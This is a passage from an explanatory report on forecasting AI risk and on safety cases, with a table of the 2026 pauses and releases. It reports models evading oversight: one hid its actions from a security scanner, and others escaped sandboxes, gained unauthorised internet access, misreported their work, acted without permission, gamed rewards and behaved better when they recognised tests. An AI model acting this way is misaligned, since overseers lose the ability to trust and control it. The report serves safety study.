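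### Safety cases

Developers use thresholds to decide when they need more evidence, and safety cases to explain why the evidence is enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies them to decisions about development as well as deployment.

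In a typical safety case, the developer names an unacceptable outcome and divides the claim that it won't happen into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. A diagram shows how the claims support one another. *Safety Cases* (2024) allows, but doesn't require, a developer to assign a probability to each claim and combine the probabilities into an overall estimate of risk.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) proposes requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI would like this documentation to reach the standard of a safety case but calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected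 behaviour.

The guidelines ask for evidence on how training shapes the model's behaviour, how well the developer contains it, and how reliably monitors detect misbehaviour. Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure for reaching a decision:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent report, which looks for weaknesses in the argument and gives an independent assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond.
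3. Senior leaders review the case, including the chief scientist and the head of safety. Any one of them can veto the run.
4. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time during training, the run pauses automatically.
5. If a new problem might invalidate the safety case, such as a security flaw, the developer activates a plan to pause every affected run.

The automatic pause is stricter than the August rule, which relied on staff to stop the activity. The plan to pause when a safety case is invalidated resembles Srivastava's register, in which a claim returns to "unresolved" once its evidence no longer applies. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express notes in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, not the use of the finished model by staff or customers. In November, OpenAI described a broader process in which a model needs one safety review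 before it moves from research to internal use and another before external release.

The developer writes the case for a run that it wants to continue, so it has a reason to overlook weaknesses. The dissent report and vetoes address this, although the people involved all work for the same company. OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will test four claims, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

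- training did not reward models for subverting their developer's intentions;
- demanding tests do not provoke such subversion;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Suppose a reviewer gives each of four claims a 95% chance of being true. If the doubts are independent, the probability that all four are true is 81%. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from 80% to 95%. A false claim doesn't necessarily lead to an incident, because another safeguard may still work.

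The risk depends heavily on whether safeguards fail independently. If a model has a 5% chance of attempting something seriously harmful, and monitors have a 10% chance overall of missing such an attempt, the risk is 0.5% if the two failures are independent. It could be as high as 5% if the models that make such attempts are also the ones that can hide them. Testing each safeguard separately can't distinguish between these cases. One of OpenAI's models deliberately disguised its actions to get past a security scanner, which gives some reason to worry about the higher figure.

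### Pauses and releases in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic made several decisions to pause, resume or release models in 2026, and their announcements show how they decide in practice. The horizon in the table is the prediction horizon, not the length of the pause.

| Decision | Options | Evidence | Horizon | Condition for resuming or widening access | Published risk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
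| Anthropic freezes changes to its training tasks, April | Keep adding tasks; freeze and repair | Flawed tasks arriving faster than staff could fix them | Not stated | New certification of every repaired task | None |
| OpenAI pauses internal use of a long-horizon model, before 20 July | Continue; pause; restore limited access | Unwanted actions during internal use | Not stated | Stronger safeguards, tested on replayed failures | None |
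| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models meant for release, summer | Continue; pause; train on a smaller scale | A break-in by its agents; signs that Astra might be Critical | Not stated | Better isolation and monitoring, more evidence of good behaviour | None |
| Anthropic pauses cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, summer | Continue; pause; resume under new controls | Unauthorised access during tests | Not stated | Isolation, live monitoring and checks before each test | None |
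| Anthropic pauses its higher-risk training tasks, summer | Continue; pause all; resume some | The same incidents | Not stated | A live monitor, with manual review of some tasks | None |
| OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Hold back; restrict some functions; release fully | Tests of ability, refusals and behaviour | Not stated | Trial by a small group before wider access to advanced cyber functions | Test rates only |
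| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models, 20 September | Continue; pause; repair and resume | An agent's unauthorised internet access | Not reported | Escape tests by AI agents, followed by repairs | None reported |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Release; hold back; retrain from the same base | More deception and overstepping than in GPT-6 Astra | Not reported | None reported for this version | None reported |

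Capability thresholds explain the restrictions on Astra and part of the summer training pause. The other decisions followed incidents, poor test results or faults in training. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it needed an approach beyond its current Preparedness Framework. A forecaster who assumed the companies would act only on their published thresholds would have missed most of these pauses. To predict decisions that thresholds don't explain, a forecaster has to rely on what companies usually do, and the record of that covers only two companies in one year.

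The published frameworks also don't fit these decisions well. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk assessment to released models, and to internal use only in some cases where a model might get around oversight. But most of the pauses concerned training, testing or internal use.

The long-horizon model posed a risk that no threshold caught. OpenAI had designed it to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one test, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its closed environment and then posted its results on a public website, although its user had told it to post them only internally. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's existing evaluations had not captured such behaviour. OpenAI therefore paused access,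 trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that judges whole sequences of actions, because each step can look acceptable by itself.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. Zhao and colleagues used the same kind of rerun for AI agents, but OpenAI published neither the number of replays nor an acceptable failure rate. It notes that the model did not always repeat its original misbehaviour. The replays also covered only known kinds of failure, many of which had probably guided the design of the safeguards. By 20 July, several weeks after access resumed, OpenAI had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards, but outsiders cannot calculate an upper limit on the risk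 from this without the number of sessions.

OpenAI's summer training pause had several parts, which ended at different times. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI first stopped its models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided task by task which work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, while smaller runs provided more evidence. A single forecast for "pause training" would have covered several strategies with very different risks.

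The September pause began after an agent in training exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* dates this incident to 20 September. OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, but announced this only on 23 October. In the meantime, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. Some reached the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the flaws they had used. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out a harder route.

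In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

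OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done and more likely to go ahead without permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI hopes to train future models from the same base model. Those would be new versions, so OpenAI would have to test them to find out whether the problems came from the base model or from the later training that it plans to replace.

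According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company similarly discarded three days of training in February after a model began gaming its rewards, then resumed from a copy saved before the behaviour appeared. During the freeze in April, it flagged more than 10% of its training tasks and reinstated them only after staff had fixed them.

Anthropic also tested whether flawed tasks cause dangerous behaviour. It trained a model on 80 real tasks that allowed cheating, then placed it in simulated cybersecurity scenarios. The model tried to break out of its simulated environment and attack other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. This comparison supports the decision to repair the tasks, because Anthropic changed the training and observed the result. It doesn't show how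 much the repairs reduced the risk in ordinary training, where flawed tasks are a small share.

Some of Anthropic's conditions for resuming tests are unusually specific. Before a cybersecurity test, its outside partners should have the model try to escape from the test environment under close supervision, and confirm that the task can be solved. During the test, a monitor should end any run that exceeds its permitted scope. Such conditions define the strategy "resume testing" more precisely, but people can still fail to follow them. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training tasks as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in use longer.

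### Astra's attack rate with its safeguards off

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, published one of the few numerical results on Astra's behaviour. It gave a pre-release version of the model tasks in a fully simulated environment, with OpenAI's filters for dangerous cyber activity switched off. Astra completed an unrequested attack on a software supplier outside its permitted targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

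The 29.2% is the rate per run on the institute's tasks under the strategy "run without these safeguards". A release decision depends on the probability of an incident among real users over a stated period, with the safeguards on. To estimate that probability from the test rate, a forecaster must know how often real use resembles the test and how many attacks the safeguards would stop.

Suppose customers run 100 million sessions a month, one in a million resembles the test, and Astra behaves in those sessions as it did in the simulation. It would then attempt about 29 successful attacks a month if nothing stopped it. If the safeguards act independently in each session, the monthly risk is:

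| Share of attacks that safeguards stop | Expected attacks per month | Risk of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.9 | 95% |
| 99% | 0.29 | 25% |
| 99.9% | 0.029 | 2.9% |

The same test result is compatible with all three risks. Astra may also behave differently when it recognises a simulation, so even the 29 is uncertain.

Comparing the two models is more informative, because both faced the same conditions, but the result also depends on the choice of tasks. OpenAI ran its own test without production safeguards, using very hard tasks that gave models an incentive to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. Sol attempted this in 56% of runs and Astra in none, which reverses the institute's ranking. One possible reason is that OpenAI counted attempts, while the institute counted completed attacks, which require skill as well as a tendency to try. OpenAI warns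 that its figures do not describe normal use.

The forecast also uses tests of the safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests, compared with 41% for Sol. Other filters might stop some of these requests, but criminals who fail can try again, so the overall risk depends on how often each happens.

The evidence behind a release can change afterwards. OpenAI (2026) noted on 22 September in Astra's system card, the document that reports its safety tests, that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations, and it added Astra's results on the new versions. A later model's scores can be compared with Astra's only if both models were tested on the same versions.

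### Shared thresholds

OpenAI proposed common capability thresholds for the industry in late 2026. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards whenever one of its models was about to cross a threshold. OpenAI argues that shared standards would keep careful companies from falling behind, and points out that it had paused its own training without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, and said the decision was independent of any security incidents. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI's proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds.

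OpenAI suggests using perplexity, together with other evaluations, as the basis for the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th of N words that actually appear, given the words before it, then:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Lower values mean better predictions. A developer can compute perplexity for any model without designing a new test for each danger, but outsiders can't verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

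OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A perplexity threshold could therefore miss a model that gains a dangerous ability, just as the capability test missed 30 dangerous versions in the invented example. The other evaluations would have to detect that ability.

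## When the decision or the forecast changes the outcome

OpenAI slowed Astra's development because it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capabilities, so the assessment changed the risk it described. This kind of feedback takes four forms.

| Feedback | AI example | Effect on forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| An action changes the risk | A filter blocks some misuse | The risk differs between strategies |
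| A published forecast prompts an action | Developers restrict a system because its forecast is high | The forecast can disprove or confirm itself |
| An action changes later measurements | The filter also improves the test score used in the next forecast | The filter's benefit can count twice |
| People or systems respond to assessment | A model behaves better when it recognises a test | Test results can understate the risk |

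Forecasts under stated strategies already account for the effect of an action, because each strategy has its own forecast. They also solve much of the problem that arises when publishing a forecast changes the outcome, though a forecaster who checks only accuracy may never notice this problem.

### A forecast that settles on the wrong answer

Suppose an industry body publishes the probability p that a new AI system will cause an incident within a year. The higher the forecast, the more tightly developers restrict the system, so the actual risk is:

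R(p) = 0.30 − 0.5p

The body first forecasts a risk of 30%, which is the risk without restrictions. Developers respond with restrictions that halve the risk, so the forecast looks twice as high as it should be. The body then sets its forecast for the next group of similar systems to the incident rate it has just seen, and repeats this every year.

| Year | Forecast | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|
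| 1 | 30% | 15% |
| 2 | 15% | 22.5% |
| 3 | 22.5% | 18.8% |
| 4 | 18.8% | 20.6% |
| 5 | 20.6% | 19.7% |

The forecast converges on 20%, where it equals the resulting risk (0.30 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20). From then on, the records match it every year. But a developer that tolerates a risk of 25% may take the 20% as a reason to lift its restrictions, and the risk will then be 30%. Like any factual risk, the 20% depends on how people handled past cases, and here the forecast influenced how they handled them.

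The body can avoid this by publishing a risk for each action: 30% with no restrictions, 20% with the current ones and 15% with the stricter ones from the first year. These figures stay correct whatever developers decide, as long as the forecast affects the risk only through the restrictions. If publication also draws criminals' attention to a weakness, the strategies must specify what the body publishes.

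Forecasts can also bring about what they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts a hospital model whose high predicted risk of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment with one whose high predicted risk of readmission can prompt follow-up care that prevents the readmission. If the risk were 0.10 + 0.5p, where p is the forecast, repeated correction would again settle on 20%, but the response to the forecast would have doubled the risk from 10%.

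### Performative prediction and retraining

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of performative predictions, which influence the outcomes they predict. A model with parameters θ leads to a distribution of cases and outcomes, D(θ), once people act on its predictions. If ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's error on a case Z, its performative risk is its average error on the cases that follow its own use:

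PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

"Risk" here means prediction error, not the chance of an incident. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would have better predicted the outcomes that followed its use. Retraining a stable model on those outcomes produces the same model, as with the forecast of 20%.

Perdomo and colleagues call the yearly correction repeated risk minimisation:

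θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

"Performative Prediction" proves that repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if ε < γ/β. ε measures how much the outcomes shift when the model changes, γ measures how sharply the error curves around its minimum, and β measures how quickly the slope of the error can change. For the yearly forecast with squared error, ε is 0.5 and γ/β is 1, so each correction halves the forecast's distance from 20%.

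Without this condition, retraining can fail to converge. Suppose developers react more strongly to the forecast p, so that the risk is 0.30 − 1.2p but never below zero. A forecast of 30% lowers the risk to zero, and a forecast of zero raises it back to 30%, so the retrained forecast alternates between the two forever.

Economists debated whether a forecast that changes the outcome can still come true. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any influential economic forecast would invalidate itself. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a correct public forecast always exists if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast (recounted in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's 2023 review, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*).

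Threshold rules break this continuity. Suppose a developer withdraws a system if its forecast risk is 10% or more, and otherwise leaves it in use with a true risk of 30%. Any forecast below 10% is too low, and any forecast of 10% or more is too high because the system is withdrawn and the risk falls to zero. No single number can be right, but a forecast of 30% if the system stays in use and zero if it is withdrawn is correct in either case.

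A stable forecast does not always have the smallest error. Suppose the body scores its forecasts by the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, counting an incident as 1 and no incident as 0. In the original example, the stable forecast of 20% scores 0.160. The best possible score is 0.149, for a forecast of 27.5%. That forecast is false, because the restrictions it prompts lower the risk to about 16%, but it scores better because rarer incidents are easier to predict. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy after publication therefore has a reason to exaggerate the risk. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing error in this way steering, as opposed to learning.

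They compare stable models to echo chambers, since the data that follow a stable model's use never challenge it. But the path towards stability can contain more information. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies outcomes that are the sum of a part unaffected by the model and a part proportional to its prediction. The yearly forecast has this form, with an unaffected part of 0.30 and a feedback strength of −0.5. Hardt shows how two rounds of retraining reveal both:

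1. The first three forecasts were 30%, 15% and 22.5%. They changed by −15 points and then by +7.5, and the ratio of the second change to the first is −0.5, the feedback strength.
2. Subtracting the feedback from the second forecast gives 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.30, the risk without restrictions.

This calculation works only while the forecast is still changing and everything else stays the same. If the unrestricted risk had fallen from 30% to 26% after the first year, the third forecast would have been 18.5%, and the same calculation would have given an unrestricted risk of 22% instead of 26%. AI systems and developers' habits both change from year to year, so the second condition is hard to meet. Each round also needs enough comparable releases to measure an incident rate.

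Hardt proves that retraining can converge even under strong feedback if it penalizes large predictions. In the example where the forecast alternates between 30% and zero, a suitable penalty makes it converge on 9.4%. The resulting risk is 18.8%, so the published forecast would be half the true risk until someone corrected for the penalty.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* takes a different route to a self-consistent forecast. Its predictor, Q, learns to answer questions about what would happen if someone published a given prediction. Before publishing the probability q of an event y, given information x, the surrounding software should check that:

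q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q))

Q̃ is the published prediction, and "do" means that someone sets it to q. The condition requires that q still be the predictor's answer after the predictor accounts for the effect of publishing q. In the yearly example, the condition is q = 0.30 − 0.5q, which gives q = 20% without rounds of trial and error.

The condition makes the published number accurate, but 20% doesn't show the risk without restrictions, so a developer would have to ask Q about that separately. One advantage of the design is that it forbids any training signal based on the effects of published predictions, so Q gets no reward for steering people with a forecast of 27.5%.

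Sometimes several numbers satisfy the condition. If a forecast below 10% doesn't interest attackers and leaves the risk at 5%, while a higher one attracts them and raises the risk to 20%, then both 5% and 20% would be accurate if published. Under the proposal, the software chooses between them using explicit, audited criteria. If no number satisfies the condition, the software can publish one that comes as close as possible. Under the 10% withdrawal rule, that number is 10%, which triggers the withdrawal. In both cases, whoever writes the criteria is deciding on an outcome as well as forecasting it.

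### Reassessment after treatment

A forecast can also be wrong because an earlier action changed its inputs. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in preventing heart attacks and strokes, where doctors reassess patients every few years.

One example is Jane, a 65-year-old woman with diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140. An ordinary prediction model gives her a ten-year risk of 17.68% with blood pressure drugs and 15.32% without, as though the drugs were harmful. A common remedy is to set the drugs' effect in the model to the value from clinical trials. This "treatment offset" model gives 12.79% with the drugs and 17.25% without.

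Jane starts the drugs and returns three months later with a blood pressure of 120. Nothing else has changed, but the model now gives her a risk of 11.05% on the drugs. It counts their benefit twice, once through her lower reading and again through the trial effect, which already includes the benefit of lower blood pressure. Its estimate of her risk without the drugs has also fallen, to 14.96%, because it treats 120 as her untreated blood pressure. Her blood pressure would probably rise if she stopped taking them, so the model understates the danger of stopping.

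Sperrin and colleagues require a forecast made before treatment to match the one made just after the treatment takes effect, if the patient followed the treatment and nothing else changed. They propose three models that meet this requirement.

**The unexposed mediator model** uses the blood pressure the patient would have without the drugs. In practice, this is the last reading before treatment, so Jane's value stays at 140. The approach gets hard to manage when many treatments affect many measurements.

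**The modifiable risk factor model** fixes the direct effects of blood pressure, weight and cholesterol on the outcome, then calculates a treatment's effect from how much it changes each factor. A doctor can therefore compare drugs, diet and exercise, even if the records don't show who exercised. The model assumes that two treatments with the same effect on a risk factor have the same effect on the outcome through that factor. Any effect that doesn't act through the three factors has to be added separately.

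**The two-component model** makes an ordinary prediction from the risk factors measured at the first visit. At later visits, it adjusts that prediction for changes in the risk factors since the first visit, using causal effects from outside studies.

| Model | Jane without drugs | With drugs, at first visit | With drugs, on return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment offset | 17.25% | 12.79% | 11.05% |
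| Unexposed mediator | 17.54% | 13.01% | 13.01% |
| Modifiable risk factor | 18.71% | 11.95% | 11.95% |
| Two-component | 16.88% | 10.74% | 10.74% |

The last two rows assume that the drugs lower her blood pressure to 120, and their figures for her return visit follow from the models' formulas. The three consistent models' estimates of her risk on the drugs still differ by more than two percentage points, so agreement between visits doesn't show that a forecast is right.

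The researchers built the models on half of the records of 2 million women and 2 million men in the United Kingdom and tested them on the other half. The average gap between predicted and observed risk was about 0.1 percentage points for every model except the modifiable risk factor model, where it was 0.5. The two-component model removed that loss of accuracy. The models differed little in how well they ranked patients. The treatment offset and unexposed mediator models scored higher, which Sperrin and colleagues attribute to their predicting risk if nobody takes the drugs. That risk varies more between people, which makes ranking easier.

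These tests are weaker than the size of the dataset suggests. Cholesterol readings were missing for 83% of people, so the researchers imputed them. More importantly, they could not observe what would have happened under other treatments, so they constructed those outcomes using the same treatment effects as in the models. The two-component model looked miscalibrated when they instead evaluated it with Keogh and van Geloven's weighting method, but that check was unreliable because a few patients had enormous weights and the estimated treatment effects were in the wrong direction. The study shows that the double counting is real and can be removed, but not how accurate the predicted risks under treatment are.

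The models also assume that risk factors would not have changed without treatment. This is reasonable over three months but less so over ten years.

### A safeguard counted twice

The same mistake is easy to make with an AI system. Suppose a system has a 10% risk of an incident, and a new filter cuts it to 5%. The filter also improves the system's score on a misuse test. At the next assessment, a forecasting model estimates a 6% risk from the better score, then halves that to 3% because the system has a filter. A developer with a limit of 4% would release the system, although its true risk is 5%.

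The forecaster can correct this in either of two ways:

- Test the system with the filter switched off. The score again indicates 10%, and halving it gives 5%.
- Keep the new score, but count only the benefit that the score doesn't capture. The filter lowers the risk from 10% to 6% through whatever the test measures and from 6% to 5% in other ways, so the remaining reduction is one sixth, and 6% × 5/6 = 5%.

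Doctors usually have to rely on a blood pressure reading from before treatment, because they can't take a patient off a drug for an hour to see what her blood pressure would be without it. A developer can switch off an external filter and rerun the test the same day, but can't switch off a safeguard that training has built into the weights. The developer then has to go back to the version before that training, and its score is out of date if the training also made the system more capable.

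Using the new score also requires that a given improvement reflect the same reduction in real misuse, however the developer achieved it. A filter tuned to the test's questions could raise the score just as much without stopping any real misuse.

### Monitoring a system that changes decisions

After release, a developer can compare forecasts with outcomes, but people are already acting on the forecasts, which can change the outcomes. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, study an algorithm that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. Doctors use the prediction to decide whether to schedule a follow-up appointment. If the appointments work, many patients with high predicted risks don't return, so a good algorithm appears to raise false alarms.

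The first decision in monitoring is which failure to look for. Feng and colleagues compare three standards:

- the algorithm's positive and negative predictions are right often enough on average;
- they are right often enough in each of several chosen groups of patients;
- its predicted probabilities are not overconfident for any kind of patient.

Each of the three standards can use either ordinary records or data from patients whose treatment was randomized with known probabilities, which makes six procedures. With ordinary records, all three need exchangeability. The first two also need positivity, because they weight patients by how likely their treatment was. An accurate algorithm makes positivity harder to satisfy, since doctors who trust it rarely go against it.

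Feng and colleagues simulated a sudden decline in the algorithm's performance in 12 settings, varying the size of the decline, which patients it affected and under which treatment. They set each procedure's chance of a false alarm to 10% over 4,000 time points. A naive monitor that ignored the doctors' response was the fastest when the decline affected everyone, but among the slowest in some other settings. It was fast partly because accuracy had already appeared to drop when doctors began using the algorithm. Of the six causal procedures, checking for overconfidence was consistently the best at detecting the decline. However, its alarms are harder to interpret, because they may reflect a small group for whom the algorithm was never well calibrated.

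Randomisation helped only in some settings. It sped up detection when the decline affected patients given a follow-up appointment, which doctors chose less often, and slowed it when the decline affected the others, because it moved patients from the common treatment to the rare one. It also made the weights less extreme. In the simulation, if the algorithm predicted that one option was 50 percentage points riskier, patients received that option about 5% of the time in ordinary care and 27% of the time under randomisation. Each patient who received it therefore counted as about 21 patients in the ordinary data and fewer than four in the randomised data. Randomisation made little difference to the overconfidence check, which doesn't use these weights. Feng and colleagues consider it reasonable for this hospital to run that check on ordinary records, provided the records include everything that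 affected both treatment and outcome.

An AI developer faces a similar problem with software that flags accounts for likely misuse. If staff suspend every flagged account, nobody learns how many would have done harm. The developer can leave a random sample of flagged accounts active and watch what happens. In the yearly forecasting example, leaving some systems unrestricted in the same way would reveal the hidden 30%.

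Held-out cases can go on to cause harm. Suppose 30% of flagged accounts would cause an incident if left alone. Holding out 100 of them gives an estimate with a 95% interval of roughly 22% to 40%, but allows about 30 incidents. Holding out 400 narrows the interval to roughly 26% to 35%, but allows about 120. This may be acceptable for spam, but hardly for break-ins at other companies. A developer could instead choose at random between suspending an account and limiting what it can do. This is safer, but the developer would learn the risk only under those two responses.

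### Models that recognise a test

People often change their behaviour when they know how someone will assess them. Perdomo and colleagues include this in their theory, giving the example of loan applicants who alter their details to get a better credit score. Users of an AI system can similarly reword a forbidden request until it gets past a filter. The AI system may also change its own behaviour in response to being tested.

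*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025) describes how Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in an evaluation. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions rarer, and they could not rule out that part of the improvement came from recognising the tests.

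*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) asked models to say which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from tests and which came from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Those models are now more than a year old, so the scores are a poor guide to what current ones can do. A model that can tell the difference when asked also may not act on it, so the causal evidence from Apollo Research and OpenAI matters more for forecasting.

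A forecast made before release can be too low if the model recognises tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the tasks it takes to be real and 0.5% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 10% of real tasks for tests, it will misbehave in 1.4% of tests and 4.55% of real tasks. A forecast based on the test rate would therefore predict less than a third of the misbehaviour that occurs after release.

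| | Share of tasks taken for tests | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 80% | 1.4% |
| Real use | 10% | 4.6% |
| Tests, after retraining | 98% | 0.6% |
| Real use, after retraining | 10% | 4.6% |

The test results understate the rate of misbehaviour in real use by a factor of more than three. If retraining only makes the model better at recognising tests, its measured misbehaviour falls by more than half but its real misbehaviour stays the same.

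A developer might count only the test runs in which the model's reasoning never mentions a test. In this example, those runs would give the correct 5% for tasks the model takes to be real, but only if its reasoning mentions a test whenever it suspects one and the unrecognised tests resemble real tasks. Tests built from real users' tasks are harder to recognise, but they don't show what the model would do in situations that no user has yet created. Replaying logged tasks has a related weakness, because it assumes that a coming change doesn't affect earlier behaviour.

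When a model can recognise tests, some results become weaker evidence than others. If it breaks into a simulated company, the developer learns that it has the ability, whether or not it knew about the simulation, but the developer learns much less if the model behaves well, since it may have recognised the test. A forecaster can therefore use the rate of misbehaviour in tests as a lower estimate of the rate in similar real tasks, provided that the model behaves no worse in tests than in real use. An upper estimate requires other evidence, such as monitoring during a small release, which is also weaker if the model can tell when its developer is watching closely.

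## Whether the causal assumptions can hold for large AI releases

Forecasts of the risk under a stated strategy assume consistency, exchangeability and positivity. In medicine, thousands of similar patients and routine record-keeping can make these assumptions plausible. Only a few companies release frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and they do so a handful of times a year, under conditions that change each time.

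### Actions, reasons and missing cases

Consistency fails if a label such as "deploy with safeguards" covers actions with different risks. Ziosi and colleagues mention gradual release, gated access and hosted access among the ways to release a system. Suppose a record contains 20 releases, all labelled "deploy with safeguards". If a forecaster divides them by three kinds of access, two strengths of safeguard and two levels of capability, the 12 combinations average fewer than two releases each.

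"Retrain" is even vaguer, since it can mean teaching a system to refuse more requests or a long training run that also makes it more capable, and the two may change the risk in opposite directions. Pooling different versions of an action is harmless if their differences don't affect the outcome, for example if two filters block the same requests. But this is hard to show for frontier models because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, many of their safeguards lack sustained evidence from real use.

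Exchangeability is doubtful because developers may restrict a system for reasons they never write down, such as a tester's unease or a private warning from a government. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies have become more open about external releases, but that far less is known about how they decide on internal use, even though staff often get the newest systems first.

The resulting error can be in either direction. If developers hold back the systems that worry them most, the record understates the risk of releasing those systems. But careful developers may both restrict more systems and build safer ones. Restricted systems then have fewer incidents partly because of who built them, and the record exaggerates the benefit of restriction.

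Medicine has a close parallel to the positivity problem. In a 2020 paper included in the review by Lin and colleagues, Pajouheshnia and colleagues warn that when there is a very strong reason to treat certain patients, estimates of their risk without treatment are biased. Nearly all such patients are treated, so collecting more records doesn't help. Similarly, as developers get better at recognising dangerous systems, they release fewer of them, and their records contain less evidence about what happens when one is released.

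A forecaster can only extrapolate from weaker systems. Suppose open release led to incidents in 1%, 2% and 4% of systems at capability levels 1, 2 and 3, and nobody has openly released a system at level 5. A straight line through these figures gives 6.8% for level 5, while continued doubling gives 16%. Neither estimate accounts for a dangerous ability that first appears at level 5.

### When one release changes another's risk

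Writing a system's outcome as Y(a) assumes that the outcome depends only on its own developer's action. Statisticians call it interference when the outcome also depends on what happens to other cases. If ten developers can each release a system or hold it back, any one system has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 potential outcomes instead of two.

Attackers and defenders can both cause interference between releases. Attackers who find a way around one system's safeguards can try it on the next, while defenders can repair the software flaws that the first system exposed. Suppose the first system with a new hacking ability has a 10% risk of an incident, and later systems have a 4% risk because of these repairs. The average risk across five first releases and 15 later ones would be 5.5%, which is too low for first releases and too high for later ones.

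Rivals may also respond to a release by releasing their own systems. Suppose a developer's system has a 4% risk, and a rival's system would have a separate 5% risk if released. If the developer's release raises the chance of a rival release from 30% to 60%, the total risk to society rises from 1.5% to 6.9%, an increase of 5.4 percentage points. The increase would be 3.9 points if the developer's release did not affect the rival's plans.

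A forecaster could simplify the problem by assuming that only one fact about other developers matters, such as whether a comparable system is already available. This reduces the 1,024 potential outcomes to four. But the assumption may be wrong, and little evidence exists to check it because, according to Ziosi and colleagues, most current tests examine models in isolation. The forecaster could instead treat the whole market as one case, which allows for interference between developers but leaves only one case per period.

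### Twenty releases without an incident

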